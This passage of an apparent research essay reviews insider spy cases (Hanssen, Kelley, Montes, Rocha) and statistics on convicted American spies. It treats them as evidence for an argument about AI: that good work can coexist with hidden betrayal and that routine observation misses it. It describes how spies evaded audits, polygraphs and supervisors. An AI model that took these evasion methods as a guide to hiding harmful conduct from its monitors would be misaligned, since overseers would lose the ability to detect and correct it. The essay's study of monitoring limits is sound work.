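The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General concluded that Hanssen was no "master spy". He used an FBI telephone line and answering machine to communicate with the KGB in 1986. He deposited KGB cash in a savings account in his own name at a bank one block from FBI headquarters, and suggested that the KGB try to recruit his best friend. But he was careful never to tell his Russian handlers his name, so a Russian who knew about the case could give the FBI clues but could not tell it whom to arrest.

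Hanssen never took a polygraph in 25 years at the FBI. After Ames's arrest, managers in the National Security Division asked for random tests, but the FBI's leaders refused, largely because they feared the tests would implicate innocent employees. Hanssen also never had to fill in a detailed financial disclosure form. The investigators who reinvestigated him in 1996 did not see his personnel file or credit reports, did not interview him, and mainly spoke to references he had supplied. According to Time, a family friend guessed that Hanssen or his wife might have inherited money, and nobody checked. Ames had explained his wealth in a similar way.

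The FBI's case database, introduced in 1995, logged every search. Hanssen made thousands of improper searches without special privileges. The FBI reviewed the logs only after an allegation, so nobody noticed that he kept looking up his own name. The inspectors thought that an audit would have identified him for investigation. The FBI therefore already had a record of the harmful part of his work. The second premise, that ordinary observation samples mostly the harmless domains, was true of Hanssen's supervisors partly because the FBI chose not to look at the rest.

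In August 1990, Hanssen's brother-in-law Mark Wauck, also an FBI agent, heard that Bonnie had found $5,000 in cash in her husband's dresser drawer. Wauck reported this and other suspicions to a supervisor in Chicago, who dismissed them. The two men later remembered the conversation very differently, but the inspectors believed that Wauck had said enough to justify a follow-up. The FBI had no rule requiring the supervisor to pass the report on and no office that collected such reports.

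In 1992 Hanssen broke into colleagues' computers and read secret files on Soviet counterintelligence. He grew nervous and reported the intrusion himself, presenting it as a test of the FBI's security, and nobody questioned his story. Five years later Earl Pitts, a former FBI agent who had pleaded guilty to spying for Moscow, mentioned the break-in when debriefers asked whether he knew of other spies. According to Webster's commission, the FBI did not follow this up because it already knew about the break-in. At the State Department, FBI technicians found a password-breaking program on Hanssen's computer. He said he needed it to install a colour printer, and he suffered no consequences.

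### Brian Kelley, the wrong suspect

In late 1986 the FBI learned that the Soviets had arrested its two most important KGB sources, both of whom Hanssen had betrayed. It formed a six-person task force, but had kept such poor track of its documents that nobody could work out which employees had known about the two men. The task force therefore investigated none of them, and in September 1987 it reported that there was no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI. A study the next year suggested that a spy at the CIA was a more likely explanation. When the search intensified in the 1990s, the FBI continued to look at the CIA, even though it had information suggesting that the spy might work at the FBI.

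The FBI's suspect was Brian Kelley, a CIA counterintelligence officer. According to The Washington Times (2011), Kelley had worked out in 1989 how Moscow communicated with its "illegals", spies who live abroad under false identities. His discovery led the FBI to Felix Bloch, a State Department official whom it suspected of spying. Hanssen told the KGB about the investigation, the KGB warned Bloch, and the case collapsed. Kelley was one of very few people at the CIA who had known about the case, and this counted against him.

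Kelley and his lawyer, John Moustakas, described what followed in CBS News' *To Catch A Spy*. Investigators secretly searched Kelley's house, tapped his phones and watched him around the clock. They gave him a polygraph under a pretext, and he passed. They then sent a man posing as a Russian intelligence officer to his door to offer him a passport and a way out of the country. Kelley reported the visit to the FBI the next morning. Moustakas said the investigators took both the passed polygraph and the report as proof of how good a spy Kelley was. Moustakas was speaking as Kelley's lawyer, but the inspectors also concluded that the FBI squad had lost some of its objectivity.

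Investigators searching the house of Brian Kelley, a CIA officer wrongly suspected of Hanssen's spying, found a hand-drawn map of his jogging routes in Nottoway Park in Vienna, Virginia. They mistook it for a plan of places to exchange documents. Hanssen and the KGB had in fact used the park for 17 exchanges between 1985 and 1989, and in 1985 Hanssen lived less than five minutes' walk away.

In August 1999 investigators confronted Kelley at CIA headquarters and told him they knew he was a spy. They told his sisters, daughters, friends and colleagues the same. Officials told one daughter, a CIA employee, in an interview room, according to The Week's *Brian Kelley, 1943–2011*. The Bend Bulletin's *Brian Kelley, 68, U.S. agent accused of being KGB spy* (2011) recounts that Kelley also heard he might well face a capital charge. The CIA suspended him with pay, for a year and a half according to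 CBS News and 21 months according to The Week. About a third of the investigators believed he was telling the truth. The FBI nevertheless sent the Justice Department a 70-page report that presented him as a spy and asked whether prosecutors could charge him. The report did not mention that several senior FBI managers had serious doubts.

David Szady, who ran the investigation, told CBS News that the leads had pointed to the CIA and that he would not have done anything differently, though he accepted that Kelley "may have been wronged". The inspectors agreed that Kelley had been an understandable first suspect, but criticised the FBI for failing to reconsider when a long investigation found no conclusive evidence against him. In February 1999, before Hanssen resumed spying that summer, Thomas Kimmel, a senior FBI agent, suggested looking for a spy inside the FBI. By his account, he was told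 that the FBI was 99.9 per cent sure there was none.

Evidence from Russia finally cleared Kelley. The FBI had spread word in Moscow that the United States would pay well for information, hoping to prove its case against him. In late 2000 it obtained a Russian intelligence file containing a recording of an August 1986 telephone call between the spy and a KGB officer. The voice was plainly not Kelley's. Some investigators argued that he must have used a go-between, until someone from the FBI recognised the voice as Hanssen's. The FBI also obtained a plastic bag the spy had used to wrap a delivery, and an examiner found two of Hanssen's fingerprints on it.

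The FBI offered Hanssen a senior post at headquarters, where it could watch him more easily, and he started there in January 2001. He later said he had come to suspect a tracking device in his car. He still left another package for the Russians on 18 February, and agents arrested him. He received a life sentence in May 2002. Kelley returned to the CIA and taught other spy-catchers about the mistakes in the case.

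### The FBI's reforms

Hanssen told his debriefers that if he had thought the risk of detection was very great, "I would never have done it". This is hard to accept entirely, because he made his last delivery and his approach in the garage with little apparent concern for his safety. But he had stopped in 1991 when the danger grew, so a real chance of discovery might have shortened his spying career. He thought a serious financial disclosure programme would have deterred him most. In 2003 the inspectors made 21 recommendations and urged the FBI to replace a system that relied on trust with one that relied on deterrence and detection.

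Four years later the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2007) found significant progress on most of the recommendations. The number of people subject to periodic or random polygraphs had risen from 550 in 2001 to 18,384 in 2005. About 10,000 employees had to file financial disclosure forms in 2006. FBI staff working at other agencies now had to submit progress reports twice a year.

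Other changes were slow or missing. The FBI still had no fully working central store for damaging information about employees. Such a store might have brought together Wauck's report and the record of the computer break-in. The FBI had abandoned one replacement for the case database in 2005 and did not expect to finish the next until December 2009. An employee could still walk out of headquarters with secret papers. For several years the FBI had also refused to create a unit dedicated solely to finding spies in its own ranks, and it agreed only after the inspectors raised the matter again during their follow-up. To reduce a backlog, it had narrowed its background reinvestigations by no longer interviewing references and neighbours unless another source raised a concern.

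The inspectors could test the reforms against the case of Leandro Aragoncillo, an FBI intelligence analyst arrested in September 2005. He had joined the previous year after passing a polygraph, and was described in his training records as an excellent trainee. By September 2004 he was searching the case database for secrets about the Philippines, where he was born, and passing them to current and former officials there. That November a colleague saw the words "Philippines" and "corruption" highlighted on his screen and reported it the same day. She mentioned that people had become more careful since the Hanssen case. The security officer doubted that anyone would do such a thing on a screen that faced the room. He walked past a couple of times to check but did not look at the search logs. The FBI received another agency's questions about Aragoncillo in March 2005 but did not audit his searches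 until July. The logs showed that, like Hanssen, he had regularly searched for his own name.

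## Ana Montes and Manuel Rocha: strong careers in the service of Cuba

Unlike Ames and Hanssen, who were weak employees for much of the time they were spying, Ana Montes and Manuel Rocha had strong careers. Montes was one of the most admired analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies intelligence to the Secretary of Defense and the armed forces. She was a Cuban agent the whole time she worked there, from September 1985 until the FBI arrested her on 21 September 2001. Rocha became a Cuban agent in 1973 and rose to be the American ambassador to Bolivia.

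The main public account of Montes is the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005). Its investigators reviewed more than 250,000 pages and over 40 transcripts of her debriefings, and interviewed Montes and 78 current and former officials. Many paper records from her early years had disappeared, and some senior officials could no longer remember what they had done. The Justice Department refused to show the investigators its classified report on Hanssen, although Congress had told them to use it as a model. Much of the public version of the review is blacked out, including most of the account of how Montes beat a polygraph in the early 1990s.

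### A Cuban agent before she was an analyst

Montes joined the Justice Department as a clerk typist in December 1979. When the FBI checked her background the next year, people who knew her described her as loyal and "very moral". She later studied Latin America at Johns Hopkins University, where she grew angry about American support for the Contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. A fellow student who was secretly helping Cuban intelligence heard her views and, in the summer of 1984, asked her to translate news articles about Nicaragua for some friends, who turned out to be a Cuban intelligence officer in New York. Over dinner that December, Montes agreed without hesitation to help, and in March 1985 she travelled secretly to Cuba by way of Madrid and Prague.

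Montes applied to the DIA in June 1985 because her job at the Justice Department gave her little access to current secrets about Nicaragua. She always denied that the Cubans had told her to apply, but her own lawyer said during the 2002 plea negotiations that they had, and that they had helped her with the application. Either way, she joined the DIA intending to pass on what she learned there. That makes her an infiltrator of the DIA, although she had entered government service five years before Cuba recruited her.

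Montes knew that the DIA, unlike the CIA, did not give applicants a polygraph. The agency had some reason to doubt her from the start. She claimed on her application a master's degree that she did not receive until 1988, after she had paid a debt to the university. Her background investigation, which ended in June 1986, nine months after she started work, raised doubts about her trustworthiness. One official suggested that she was disloyal because she opposed American policy in Nicaragua. Security staff asked other offices to consider dismissing her while she was still on probation, but officials could not agree whether the problem belonged to security or to personnel, and took no formal action. In 1991 she admitted to another false statement on her application. The reviewer noted a tendency to "twist the truth" but renewed her access, partly because the lie was six years old.

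### The analyst's work and the spy's

Montes said she could not tell a corporal from a colonel when she arrived at the DIA. She took courses, visited military bases and learned quickly. Her supervisors promoted her repeatedly in her first three years, but she then waited more than ten years for another promotion. In the early 1990s she consistently earned the highest annual ratings, and managers recalled giving her the difficult jobs. She moved to Cuban affairs in February 1993. George Tenet, then the deputy director of central intelligence, later gave her a National Intelligence Certificate of Distinction, one of the highest awards an American intelligence officer could receive. Many Defense Department officials called her "Ms. Cuba". Analysts elsewhere in the government thought less of her and found her rigid. She told her debriefers that the awards had been somewhat embarrassing, since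 she had devoted her life to working against the government that gave them.

She met her Cuban handlers every two or three weeks, usually at weekends, in Washington restaurants close to a Metro station. She had decided early on never to take classified documents out of the building, where guards searched bags at random. Instead she memorised what she read and repeated it or wrote it down afterwards. The Department of Defense Inspector General found no evidence that she ever broke this rule. In 1992 she did photograph her own security file, which she had obtained legally through a Privacy Act request. The Cubans were mainly interested that an American official could make such a request.

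Montes also believed that the DIA could trace what she looked up on its computers, so she searched only for subjects she could explain as part of her job. An audit like the one that might have exposed Hanssen would have shown only a Cuba analyst reading about Cuba, and her supervisors could have watched her at her desk all day without seeing her do anything wrong. Her case therefore supports the second premise of the argument about AI, on the limits of ordinary observation, better than either earlier case does. The fear of monitoring probably did keep her from copying documents, which limited Cuba to what she could remember.

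### A colleague's suspicion in 1996

On 24 February 1996 Cuban fighter planes shot down two aircraft belonging to Brothers to the Rescue, a group of Cuban exiles based in Florida. The next morning the DIA called Montes in and sent her to the Pentagon, where she advised the task force handling the crisis for about two weeks.

On the day before the attack, Montes had arranged for officials to debrief representatives of the Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group that had just sent retired American officers on a tour of Cuba. About a day after the attack, one of the group's representatives told the press that the United States shared the blame. One of Montes's co-workers suspected that Cuban intelligence had orchestrated these events to influence American opinion, and that she had helped. He had also heard that on her first day at the Pentagon she had received a phone call,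 become visibly agitated and left early. Montes said she had simply been exhausted.

He reported his suspicions in April 1996, but a DIA agent did not interview Montes until November. She first thought the interview was part of a routine review of her security clearance. When she realised that it concerned the attack on the planes, she relaxed and answered every question satisfactorily. The agent also spoke to other officials who knew about the debriefing, who confirmed her account. With nothing to substantiate the allegation, the matter lapsed. The inquiry had checked her account of one meeting, which was apparently accurate, but this could reveal little about her dinners with Cuban handlers. Her routine review ended the following March without concerns, and in May 1997 she gained access to another secret programme.

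### How investigators found her

By 1998 the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent inside American intelligence. Investigators first thought the agent probably worked at the CIA, as they did in the search that led to Brian Kelley. They also had a clue that the agent had travelled to the American naval base at Guantanamo Bay. But the Air Force's transport command routinely destroyed its records after six months, and the search of travel records produced no leads. The Defense Department was on the FBI's list of places to look, but the investigators had not reached it.

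In September 2000 the DIA's own counterintelligence agents began to focus on Montes. They first tried to persuade the FBI through informal contacts, and on 13 October they showed the FBI evidence that she fitted its profile of the unknown spy. The inspectors thought that a formal written referral might have brought a faster response, but the DIA had no standard procedure for sending one. They blamed the earlier delays on "management indifference", rivalry between agencies and personal rancour, but described the investigation that followed the October meeting as a model of cooperation.

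Even then, her reputation continued to bring her opportunities. In November 2000 the National Intelligence Council, which advises the government's most senior officials, approved her for a research fellowship that no DIA employee had held before. She never took it up. The FBI wanted to keep watching her in the hope that she would lead it to other Cuban agents, but after the attacks of 11 September 2001 the DIA's director refused to wait. The United States was about to go to war in Afghanistan, and Montes was due to join a team supporting the bombing campaign. She noticed people following her in the week before her arrest but did not flee, because she felt she could not abandon the people she was helping. She pleaded guilty in March 2002, received a 25-year sentence and left prison in January 2023.

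### Was her analysis slanted?

The DIA received the good analysis it praised if Montes only leaked secrets, but if she also shaped her conclusions to suit Havana, her award-winning work was part of the betrayal.

The Center for Free Cuba's *Ana Belen Montes was released from federal prison tonight* calls Montes an agent of influence who played down Cuba's military capabilities in briefings for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the National Security Council and the State Department. It also notes that she drafted a Pentagon report in 1997. The group campaigns against the Cuban government, which is no reason to dismiss the charge, but the charge needs more support than her reassuring assessments. Soviet and Russian aid to Cuba had shrunk after 1991, so an honest analyst might also have concluded that Cuba's forces were weak.

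Montes told her debriefers that she tried very hard not to say or write anything at work that she could not support with the available intelligence. She had a selfish reason for this, because an analyst whose work looked biased would soon have lost her access. But an analyst can slant a carefully sourced paper without writing a false sentence, by leaving out a report or giving it less weight. Montes also had influence beyond her own papers. In a certificate, Tenet praised her for fostering a shared strategy among the government's Cuba analysts.

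The public part of the Department of Defense Inspector General's review does not settle whether Montes slanted her analysis. It calls her "a major contributor to the success of an organization", which is a judgement of her performance. A separate damage assessment, finished in January 2005, concentrated on the secrets she might have given away, not on whether her conclusions were sound. Settling the question would require comparing her papers with the intelligence she had at the time and with what other analysts made of the same material. Her leaking is established, but until someone publishes such a comparison, the slanting remains a plausible suspicion.

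### Manuel Rocha

Rocha was born in Colombia, grew up in New York and went to Yale. In 1973, while in Chile, he formed a relationship with Cuban intelligence. He became an American citizen in 1978. *Prosecutors aim to strip U.S. citizenship from diplomat-turned-spy* (Goodman and Mustian, 2026) reports that he took master's degrees at Harvard and Georgetown at Havana's direction, on his way to the State Department. He worked there from 1981 to 2002. The Justice Department reported that he admitted seeking the job in order to serve Cuba. According to another Justice Department statement, Cuban intelligence had similarly told Kendall Myers to look for work at the State Department or the CIA.

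Rocha's posts suited his work for Cuba. He served on the National Security Council in 1994 and 1995, spent the next two years as the second most senior American diplomat in Havana, and was ambassador to Bolivia from 2000 to 2002. He later advised the head of the US military command responsible for Latin America.

The FBI received a tip about Rocha some time before November 2022. That month an undercover agent messaged him "from your friends in Havana", and Rocha agreed to meet at a church in Miami the next day. On the way he took precautions against being followed, as his Cuban handlers had once taught him. Over several meetings he called the United States "the enemy" and described his work for Cuba as "more than a grand slam". CBS News reported in *Victor Manuel Rocha, ex-U.S. ambassador who spied for Cuba for decades* (2024) that he lost his temper at the last meeting, in June 2023, when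 the agent asked whether he was still with the Cubans.

Rocha told the agent that Havana had instructed him to "lead a normal life" and that he had posed as a right-wing person as cover. John Feeley, a former ambassador to Panama who had once worked under Rocha, remembered him as apolitical in earlier years. When they met in 2019, Rocha had become such a fervent supporter of Donald Trump that Feeley felt uncomfortable, but it never occurred to Feeley that this was an act. Feeley also said Rocha had been good at his job and a generous mentor, though he had a large ego.

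On 12 April 2024 Rocha pleaded guilty to conspiracy and to acting as an illegal agent of Cuba. The judge gave him 15 years in prison, the most the law allowed for those two counts, and fined him $500,000. Prosecutors did not charge him with espionage. According to CBS News, a Justice Department official suggested that they lacked the evidence because so much time had passed since the most serious conduct.

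That official, David Newman, warned in *Principal Deputy Assistant Attorney General David Newman Delivers Remarks on Sentencing* that the government would never know the full harm Rocha had caused. The plea agreement requires Rocha to help with the damage assessment, and officials questioned him during his first months in prison. Two years later, Goodman and Mustian reported that it was unclear what the officials had learned. They also reported that a veteran CIA officer had received a warning about Rocha nearly two decades earlier, after Rocha had left the State Department. The CIA had known since 1987 that Fidel Castro had a highly placed "super mole" in the American government, and some officials suspected it was Rocha.

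In May 2026 the Justice Department sued to revoke Rocha's citizenship, arguing that he obtained it by lying about his loyalties while already spying for Cuba. That July a State Department report cited both Rocha and Montes and accused Cuba of grooming students at elite American universities to infiltrate the U.S. government, according to Local 10's *In new report, Trump administration accuses Cuba of promoting left-wing terrorism* (2026). The Trump administration was then pressing for an end to communist rule in Cuba, and AFP's *US accuses Cuba of sweeping spy campaign, aiding American left* (2026) found little new information in the report.

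An episode in Bolivia raises the same doubt about Rocha's work that critics raise about Montes's analysis. As ambassador, he publicly warned Bolivians that electing Evo Morales, a left-wing admirer of Castro, would put American aid at risk. The warning made Morales more popular, and Morales thanked Rocha as his "best campaign chief". At the time it must have looked like a clumsy attempt to serve Washington. It may have been that, or Rocha may have foreseen the result. No public evidence settles the question, and much of his diplomatic career is open to the same two readings.

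### Good work without loyalty

Ames may have been loyal to the CIA before April 1985, but Montes and Rocha were already serving Cuba when they applied to the DIA and the State Department. Their good work benefited their employers, but it also benefited Cuba by keeping them in posts where they could see secrets. Rocha's loud hostility to Cuba was not evidence of loyalty, because he gave up nothing by expressing it.

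Montes told the Cubans that she would report only on countries that interested her, at first mainly Nicaragua and later Cuba, and that she would not seek out secrets beyond her own work. At various times she also covered Brazil, Panama and the Dominican Republic. If her account is true, she may have done that work much as a loyal analyst would have. This is the closest any of the four spies came to being "loyal elsewhere".

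But she set that limit herself and could change it. In 1990 Nicaraguans voted in a new president, and the cause she had started spying for largely disappeared. She kept reporting on Nicaragua while she looked for a transfer to Cuban affairs, and decided that Cuba now needed her protection. The Center for a Free Cuba also links information she passed in 1987 to the deaths of 65 Salvadoran soldiers and at least one American. If that is right, she was already betraying secrets about El Salvador, where she sympathised with the insurgents. She kept the DIA's secrets about Brazil only because she had no cause there.

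Montes and Rocha are more accurately described as useful elsewhere than as loyal elsewhere. Montes supports the first premise, that good conduct can coexist with betrayal, more strongly than Ames or Hanssen does, because her assigned work earned such high ratings. But neither she nor Rocha shows that a person can be loyal in most of a job and disloyal in the rest.

### The four cases compared

| | Ames | Hanssen | Montes | Rocha |
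|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start of spying** | About 23 years after joining the CIA full time | Nearly 4 years after joining the FBI | 9 months before joining the DIA | About 8 years before joining the State Department |
| **Time before arrest** | Almost 9 years | Just over 21 years, about 9 of them active | Nearly 17 years | About 50 years, 21 of them at the State Department |
| **Quality of work** | Uneven, and often poor in later posts | Good with computers, otherwise mediocre | Top ratings and awards at the DIA; less admired elsewhere | Rose to ambassador; good at his job, according to a colleague |
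| **Where the harm lay** | Identities of Soviet sources, ten of whom died | Soviet sources, nuclear war plans, double agents | Secrets about Cuba and Nicaragua; possibly slanted analysis | Largely unknown; he had access to secrets and influence on policy |
| **Warning signs** | Sudden wealth, unreported meetings, drinking | Unexplained cash, a computer break-in, searches for his own name | False statements on her application, a colleague's report | A warning to a CIA officer, after he had left the State Department |
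| **How exposed** | Bank deposits that matched his meetings | A Russian file with his voice, and fingerprints on a bag | A match with the FBI's profile of an unknown spy | A tip, then meetings with an undercover agent |

The warning signs look much clearer in the table than they did at the time, because everyone who wrote about these cases already knew who the spy was. Montes's co-worker was right about her, but the inquiry does not count the innocent DIA employees whose colleagues reported them for equally thin reasons. The Department of Defense Inspector General also found that Montes shared a sense of intellectual superiority with Ames and Hanssen, and Feeley noticed something similar in Rocha. Many loyal officials also think they are cleverer than their colleagues, but inspector general reports on spies do not cover them.

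Case reports also cover only spies who were caught. One Defense Department counterintelligence official told the inspectors, "We only really catch the dumb spies". If that is even partly true, the poor work of Ames and Hanssen may reflect who gets caught more than how spies usually perform. Montes and Rocha did better work, and neither was exposed through a supervisor's complaint about it. Some equally capable spies may have retired unsuspected. Others may have spied briefly, then served loyally for the rest of their careers, and their cases would be the best evidence for or against the idea of loyalty elsewhere.

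## What the records of convicted American spies show

Ames, Hanssen, Montes and Rocha are famous partly because they spied for so long before being caught, so they are poor evidence of how long spies usually go undetected. The best public count comes from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC). The US Defense Department set it up in 1986, the year after the arrest of John Walker, a Navy radioman who had sold code material to the Soviet Union for 17 years. Its researchers keep a database of Americans who spied against their own country or tried to. In 1992 they reported on 117 people. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) covers 150, *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008) covers 173, and *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209.

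### Who counts as a case

The researchers worked mainly from newspapers, biographies and other published accounts, which coders turned into variables using a detailed codebook. Besides people convicted of espionage, the database includes those who defected, killed themselves before trial, received immunity or pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, as long as there was clear evidence that they had spied or tried to.

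Many of the 209 were not insiders in the ordinary sense. Herbig's 2017 study lists 62 who had no security clearance when they began. Of these, 21 relied on an accomplice who had access, and ten sold what they remembered from earlier jobs. Their occupations included pizza parlour clerk and taekwondo instructor. The definition of espionage also widened as prosecutors began to bring more cases over press leaks and illegal exports. Classic espionage (passing protected defence information to a foreign government) made up 95% of the cases that began in the 1980s but only 78% of those that began later. Other studies have a different scope. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019), for instance, covers only Defense Department cases from 1985 to 2017.

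Individual entries can be wrong. Herbig's list gives 1980 as the year Montes started spying, but according to the text of the same report, she met the woman who recruited her in 1984. Such errors have little effect on broad percentages, but they are a reason not to rely on small differences.

The coders collected information on each person's biography, employment and clearance, acts of espionage, motives and punishment, but had no category for how well the person did the rest of the job. The database therefore cannot show whether people who betrayed their employer in one part of a job behaved well in the rest, though it can show how they came to start spying and how long they did it while employed.

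### How long the spying lasted

Herbig's 2017 study groups the 209 people by whether they began spying in the early Cold War, in the 1980s, or later.

| | Began 1947–1979 (68 people) | Began 1980–1989 (74 people) | Began 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Passed nothing before interception** | 9% | 39% | 28% |
| **Spied for less than a year** | 20% | 13% | 21% |
| **Spied for one to five years** | 34% | 22% | 33% |
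| **Spied for five years or more** | 37% | 26% | 18% |
| **Volunteered** | 51% | 64% | 59% |
| **Aged 40 or over at the start** | 24% | 24% | 51% |
| **Money as only or main motive** | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| **Divided loyalties as only or main motive** | 22% | 18% | 35% |

Over the whole period, 54 people (26%) never passed any information, and another 38 spied for less than a year. Fifty-six people (27%) spied for at least five years, or 36% of those who did pass information. Ames, Hanssen and Montes belong to this long-lasting minority, which is too large for them to be considered anomalies. But they spied for much longer than the typical known spy.

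A long honest career followed by a long betrayal, as in Ames's case, must be rarer still, because no more than 27% of the group can fit that pattern. The reports give no figure for how many years people had worked or held a clearance before their first act. The nearest evidence is a comparison by Herbig and Wiskoff, who found that the greatest risk of losing critical secrets came from people who had held positions of trust for some years. These spies were generally older, better educated and more often married than those who failed. Ames was also unusually well paid, as one of only four people in the database who made a million dollars or more.

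So many spies failed in the 1980s because young, low-ranking servicemen tried to sell secrets for quick money and were often caught at the first attempt. Herbig and Wiskoff thought "decade of the unsuccessful spy" described the period better than the usual "decade of the spy". These amateurs lower the average length of spying in the database, but they are weak evidence of how long a competent, trusted official could go on spying.

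In the 2002 data, among people who passed information, 45% of those in groups of three or more kept going for over five years, compared with 27% of those who, like Hanssen, worked alone. However, only 25 people were in groups, and several belonged to the same ring.

The share of spies who lasted five years or more fell from 37% to 26% and then to 18%. Herbig calls this heartening for the people who hunt spies, and it may be, but part of the fall could be due to the limits of the data. Nobody who began in 2012 could have reached five years by 2015, and anyone who began in the 1990s and was still undetected is missing. Rocha had been working for Cuba since 1973, but he is not in the 2017 list because the FBI did not arrest him until 2023.

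### Volunteers, recruits and infiltrators

Of the 207 people whose route into spying the researchers could establish, 120 volunteered and 87 were recruited, 57 by foreign intelligence services and 30 by friends or relatives. Like most of the group, Ames and Hanssen volunteered. Volunteers most often began by telephoning or walking into a foreign embassy, even though the press had widely reported that the FBI watched the embassies spies were most likely to approach.

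Herbig and Wiskoff concluded that "very few people" seek access to secrets intending to spy, and that most spies decide to do so later, as their needs and opportunities change. The exceptions include Montes, Edward Buchanan, and James Clark. Buchanan admitted that he had joined the Air Force planning to sell secrets, but investigators caught him before his clearance came through. Clark had been spying for East Germany for about ten years when he applied for a clearance as a government contractor in 1986. He received it after lying about his long involvement with communist groups.

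Unlike infiltrators, most known spies seem to have spent some time in their jobs with no plan to betray anyone. Their early good conduct may have been sincere, but it did not prevent their later spying. It is also weak evidence of whether they stayed loyal in the rest of the job once they had started spying.

Routine checks did not reliably catch active spies. At least six people received or kept a clearance while spying. One of them, Army warrant officer James Hall, passed two reinvestigations while selling documents to East Germany and the Soviet Union, even though he lived lavishly and gave conflicting explanations for it.

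Colleagues sometimes did better. Co-workers' reports helped expose Jonathan Pollard, a Navy analyst who took classified reports for Israel and kept asking for documents outside his field. But Jeffrey Carney, an Air Force sergeant who spied for East Germany, recalled that people twice walked in while he was photographing secret documents, apologised for disturbing him and left. Ames's colleagues also let suspicious behaviour pass.

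### Motives and personal crises

Money was the most common main motive in all three periods, but its lead over divided loyalties had almost disappeared among people who began spying after 1989. Herbig uses "divided loyalties" to mean putting another country or cause before the United States. Disgruntlement, usually over treatment at work, was the main motive for 17% of the earliest group, 7% of those who began in the 1980s and 15% of the most recent group.

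Motives probably affect how narrow a betrayal is. Someone who spies for money has a reason to sell anything a buyer wants, as Ames did whenever a new post gave him access. Someone who spies for a cause may leave unrelated secrets alone, as Montes said she did. Divided loyalties have become a more common motive, so recent spies might have been more likely to confine their betrayal to particular subjects. This is a guess, because the database records motives but not the full range of secrets each person left alone.

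The figures for motives are also less reliable than they look. Herbig's 2008 study reported that, among people who began spying after 1989 from a single motive, 57% acted from divided loyalties and 7% for money. The 7% was one person, so the group had about 14 people, and the 57% was about eight. By 2017, with more cases, seven people had spied only for money and nine only from divided loyalties. Coders also had to judge motives from published accounts, and for some people the only evidence was what they said after their arrest.

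Many spies had been through a personal crisis shortly before they began. Herbig and Wiskoff looked for events such as a death in the family, a divorce, a new relationship or a move, and found that 41 of 150 people (27%) had experienced at least one in the months before their first attempt. The figure was 57 of 173 (33%) in the 2008 study, which covered the six to eight months beforehand. The 2017 study does not give a comparable total, but it records trouble with debt for 68 of 209 people, marital problems for 20 and affairs for 20, with some people counted more than once.

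Ames, with his separation and debts, fits the pattern well, but so do a great many people who never spy. Herbig and Wiskoff point out that most people have unexpected ups and downs in any eight-month period. Crises may well have led some people to spy, but the percentages are not enough to establish this. The percentages may also be too low, because newspapers wrote much more about the private lives of famous spies than about those of obscure ones.

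### The spies who are missing

Who appears in a database of known spies depends on who got caught and how the government handled them. In 1954 the CIA and the Justice Department secretly agreed that the CIA alone could decide whether to refer its own officers for investigation. President Ford ended the arrangement in 1976. Until the late 1970s, officials often preferred to remove a spy quietly, because a trial might reveal the secrets they wanted to protect. Then the Carter administration began to favour prosecution, and Congress passed laws that made it easier to watch suspects and to protect secrets in court.

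Herbig and Wiskoff attribute a threefold increase in public espionage cases in the 1980s partly to these changes. The changes also help explain why servicemen dominate the early records. A CIA officer who spied in 1960 as Ames did in 1985 might have left the agency without the public learning of it.

The database also underrepresents skilled spies, because they are less likely to be caught. For example, if 50 skilled and 50 careless people spied, and the authorities caught 30% of the skilled spies and 60% of the careless ones, the database would contain 15 skilled spies and 30 careless ones. Skilled spies would make up a third of the database, although they were half of all the spies.

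This result doesn't depend on the overall catch rate. If 10% of skilled spies and 20% of the others were caught, skilled spies would still make up a third of the database. If *s* is the true share of skilled spies, and they are half as likely to be caught, their share of the database is *s* / (2 − *s*). A true share of 20% appears as 11%, and a true share of 80% appears as 67%. The error is serious but never more than about 17 percentage points. It grows quickly as the gap in catch rates widens. If skilled spies were only a tenth as likely to be caught, a true share of 50% would appear as 9%.

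The same arithmetic applies to the real figures. If people who spied for five years or more were half as likely to be caught as everyone else, they would make up about 42% of all spies and would-be spies, not 27%. Nobody knows the true ratio, and long-term spies could instead be more likely to be caught, because a longer career offers more chances to make a mistake and more time for a defector to bring out a file on them.

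Suppose instead that every active spy has a 10% chance of being caught each year, and no chance after stopping. Someone who intends to spy for ten years then has about a 65% chance of being caught, compared with 10% for someone who stops after one. On that assumption, the database overrepresents persistent spies relative to those who sold a few documents and stopped. Hanssen might never have appeared in it if he had stopped for good in 1981.

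The database cannot show whether most of the spies missing from it spied for decades, like Rocha, or spied briefly and then stopped.

The records also include no loyal employees for comparison. Herbig and Wiskoff found that 80% of the 150 spies had shown at least one kind of behaviour or circumstance that counts against a person in a clearance decision, such as heavy drinking, debt or close foreign ties. But they could not tell whether this rate was higher than among the millions of people with clearances who never spied. If most of those people had similar histories, the 80% figure would be of little use to a security officer.

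Insiders can also do harm in ways other than espionage, and Britain's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), the predecessor of NPSA, collected such cases too. CPNI's *Insider Misuse of IT Systems* sorts most of the cases involving computers into five groups: helping outsiders break into a network, taking out sensitive information, looking up records or corrupting a process without permission, sabotage, and fraud. An employee can do any of these things without a foreign handler or secrets to sell, and such a case would not appear in PERSEREC's database.

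## CERT studies of sabotage, theft and fraud by employees

Since 2002 CERT, the security group at Carnegie Mellon University, has collected cases of employees who harmed their employers. It began by working with the US Secret Service, which investigates financial and computer crime, to gather about 150 incidents from 1996 to 2002 in banking, telecommunications, government and other important sectors. By 2012 the collection held more than 700 cases. CERT sorts them into computer sabotage, fraud, espionage and theft of intellectual property, such as source code that an employee takes to a competitor.

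For each incident in the joint study, researchers read court records, investigators' files and news reports, interviewed police and company staff, and answered several hundred set questions about the offender and the attack. They worked backward from the harm to the moment when the offender first had the idea. They interviewed only two of the 26 offenders in their first report and one of the 49 in the next. Most of what they learned about an offender's conduct at work came from people who already knew about the crime.

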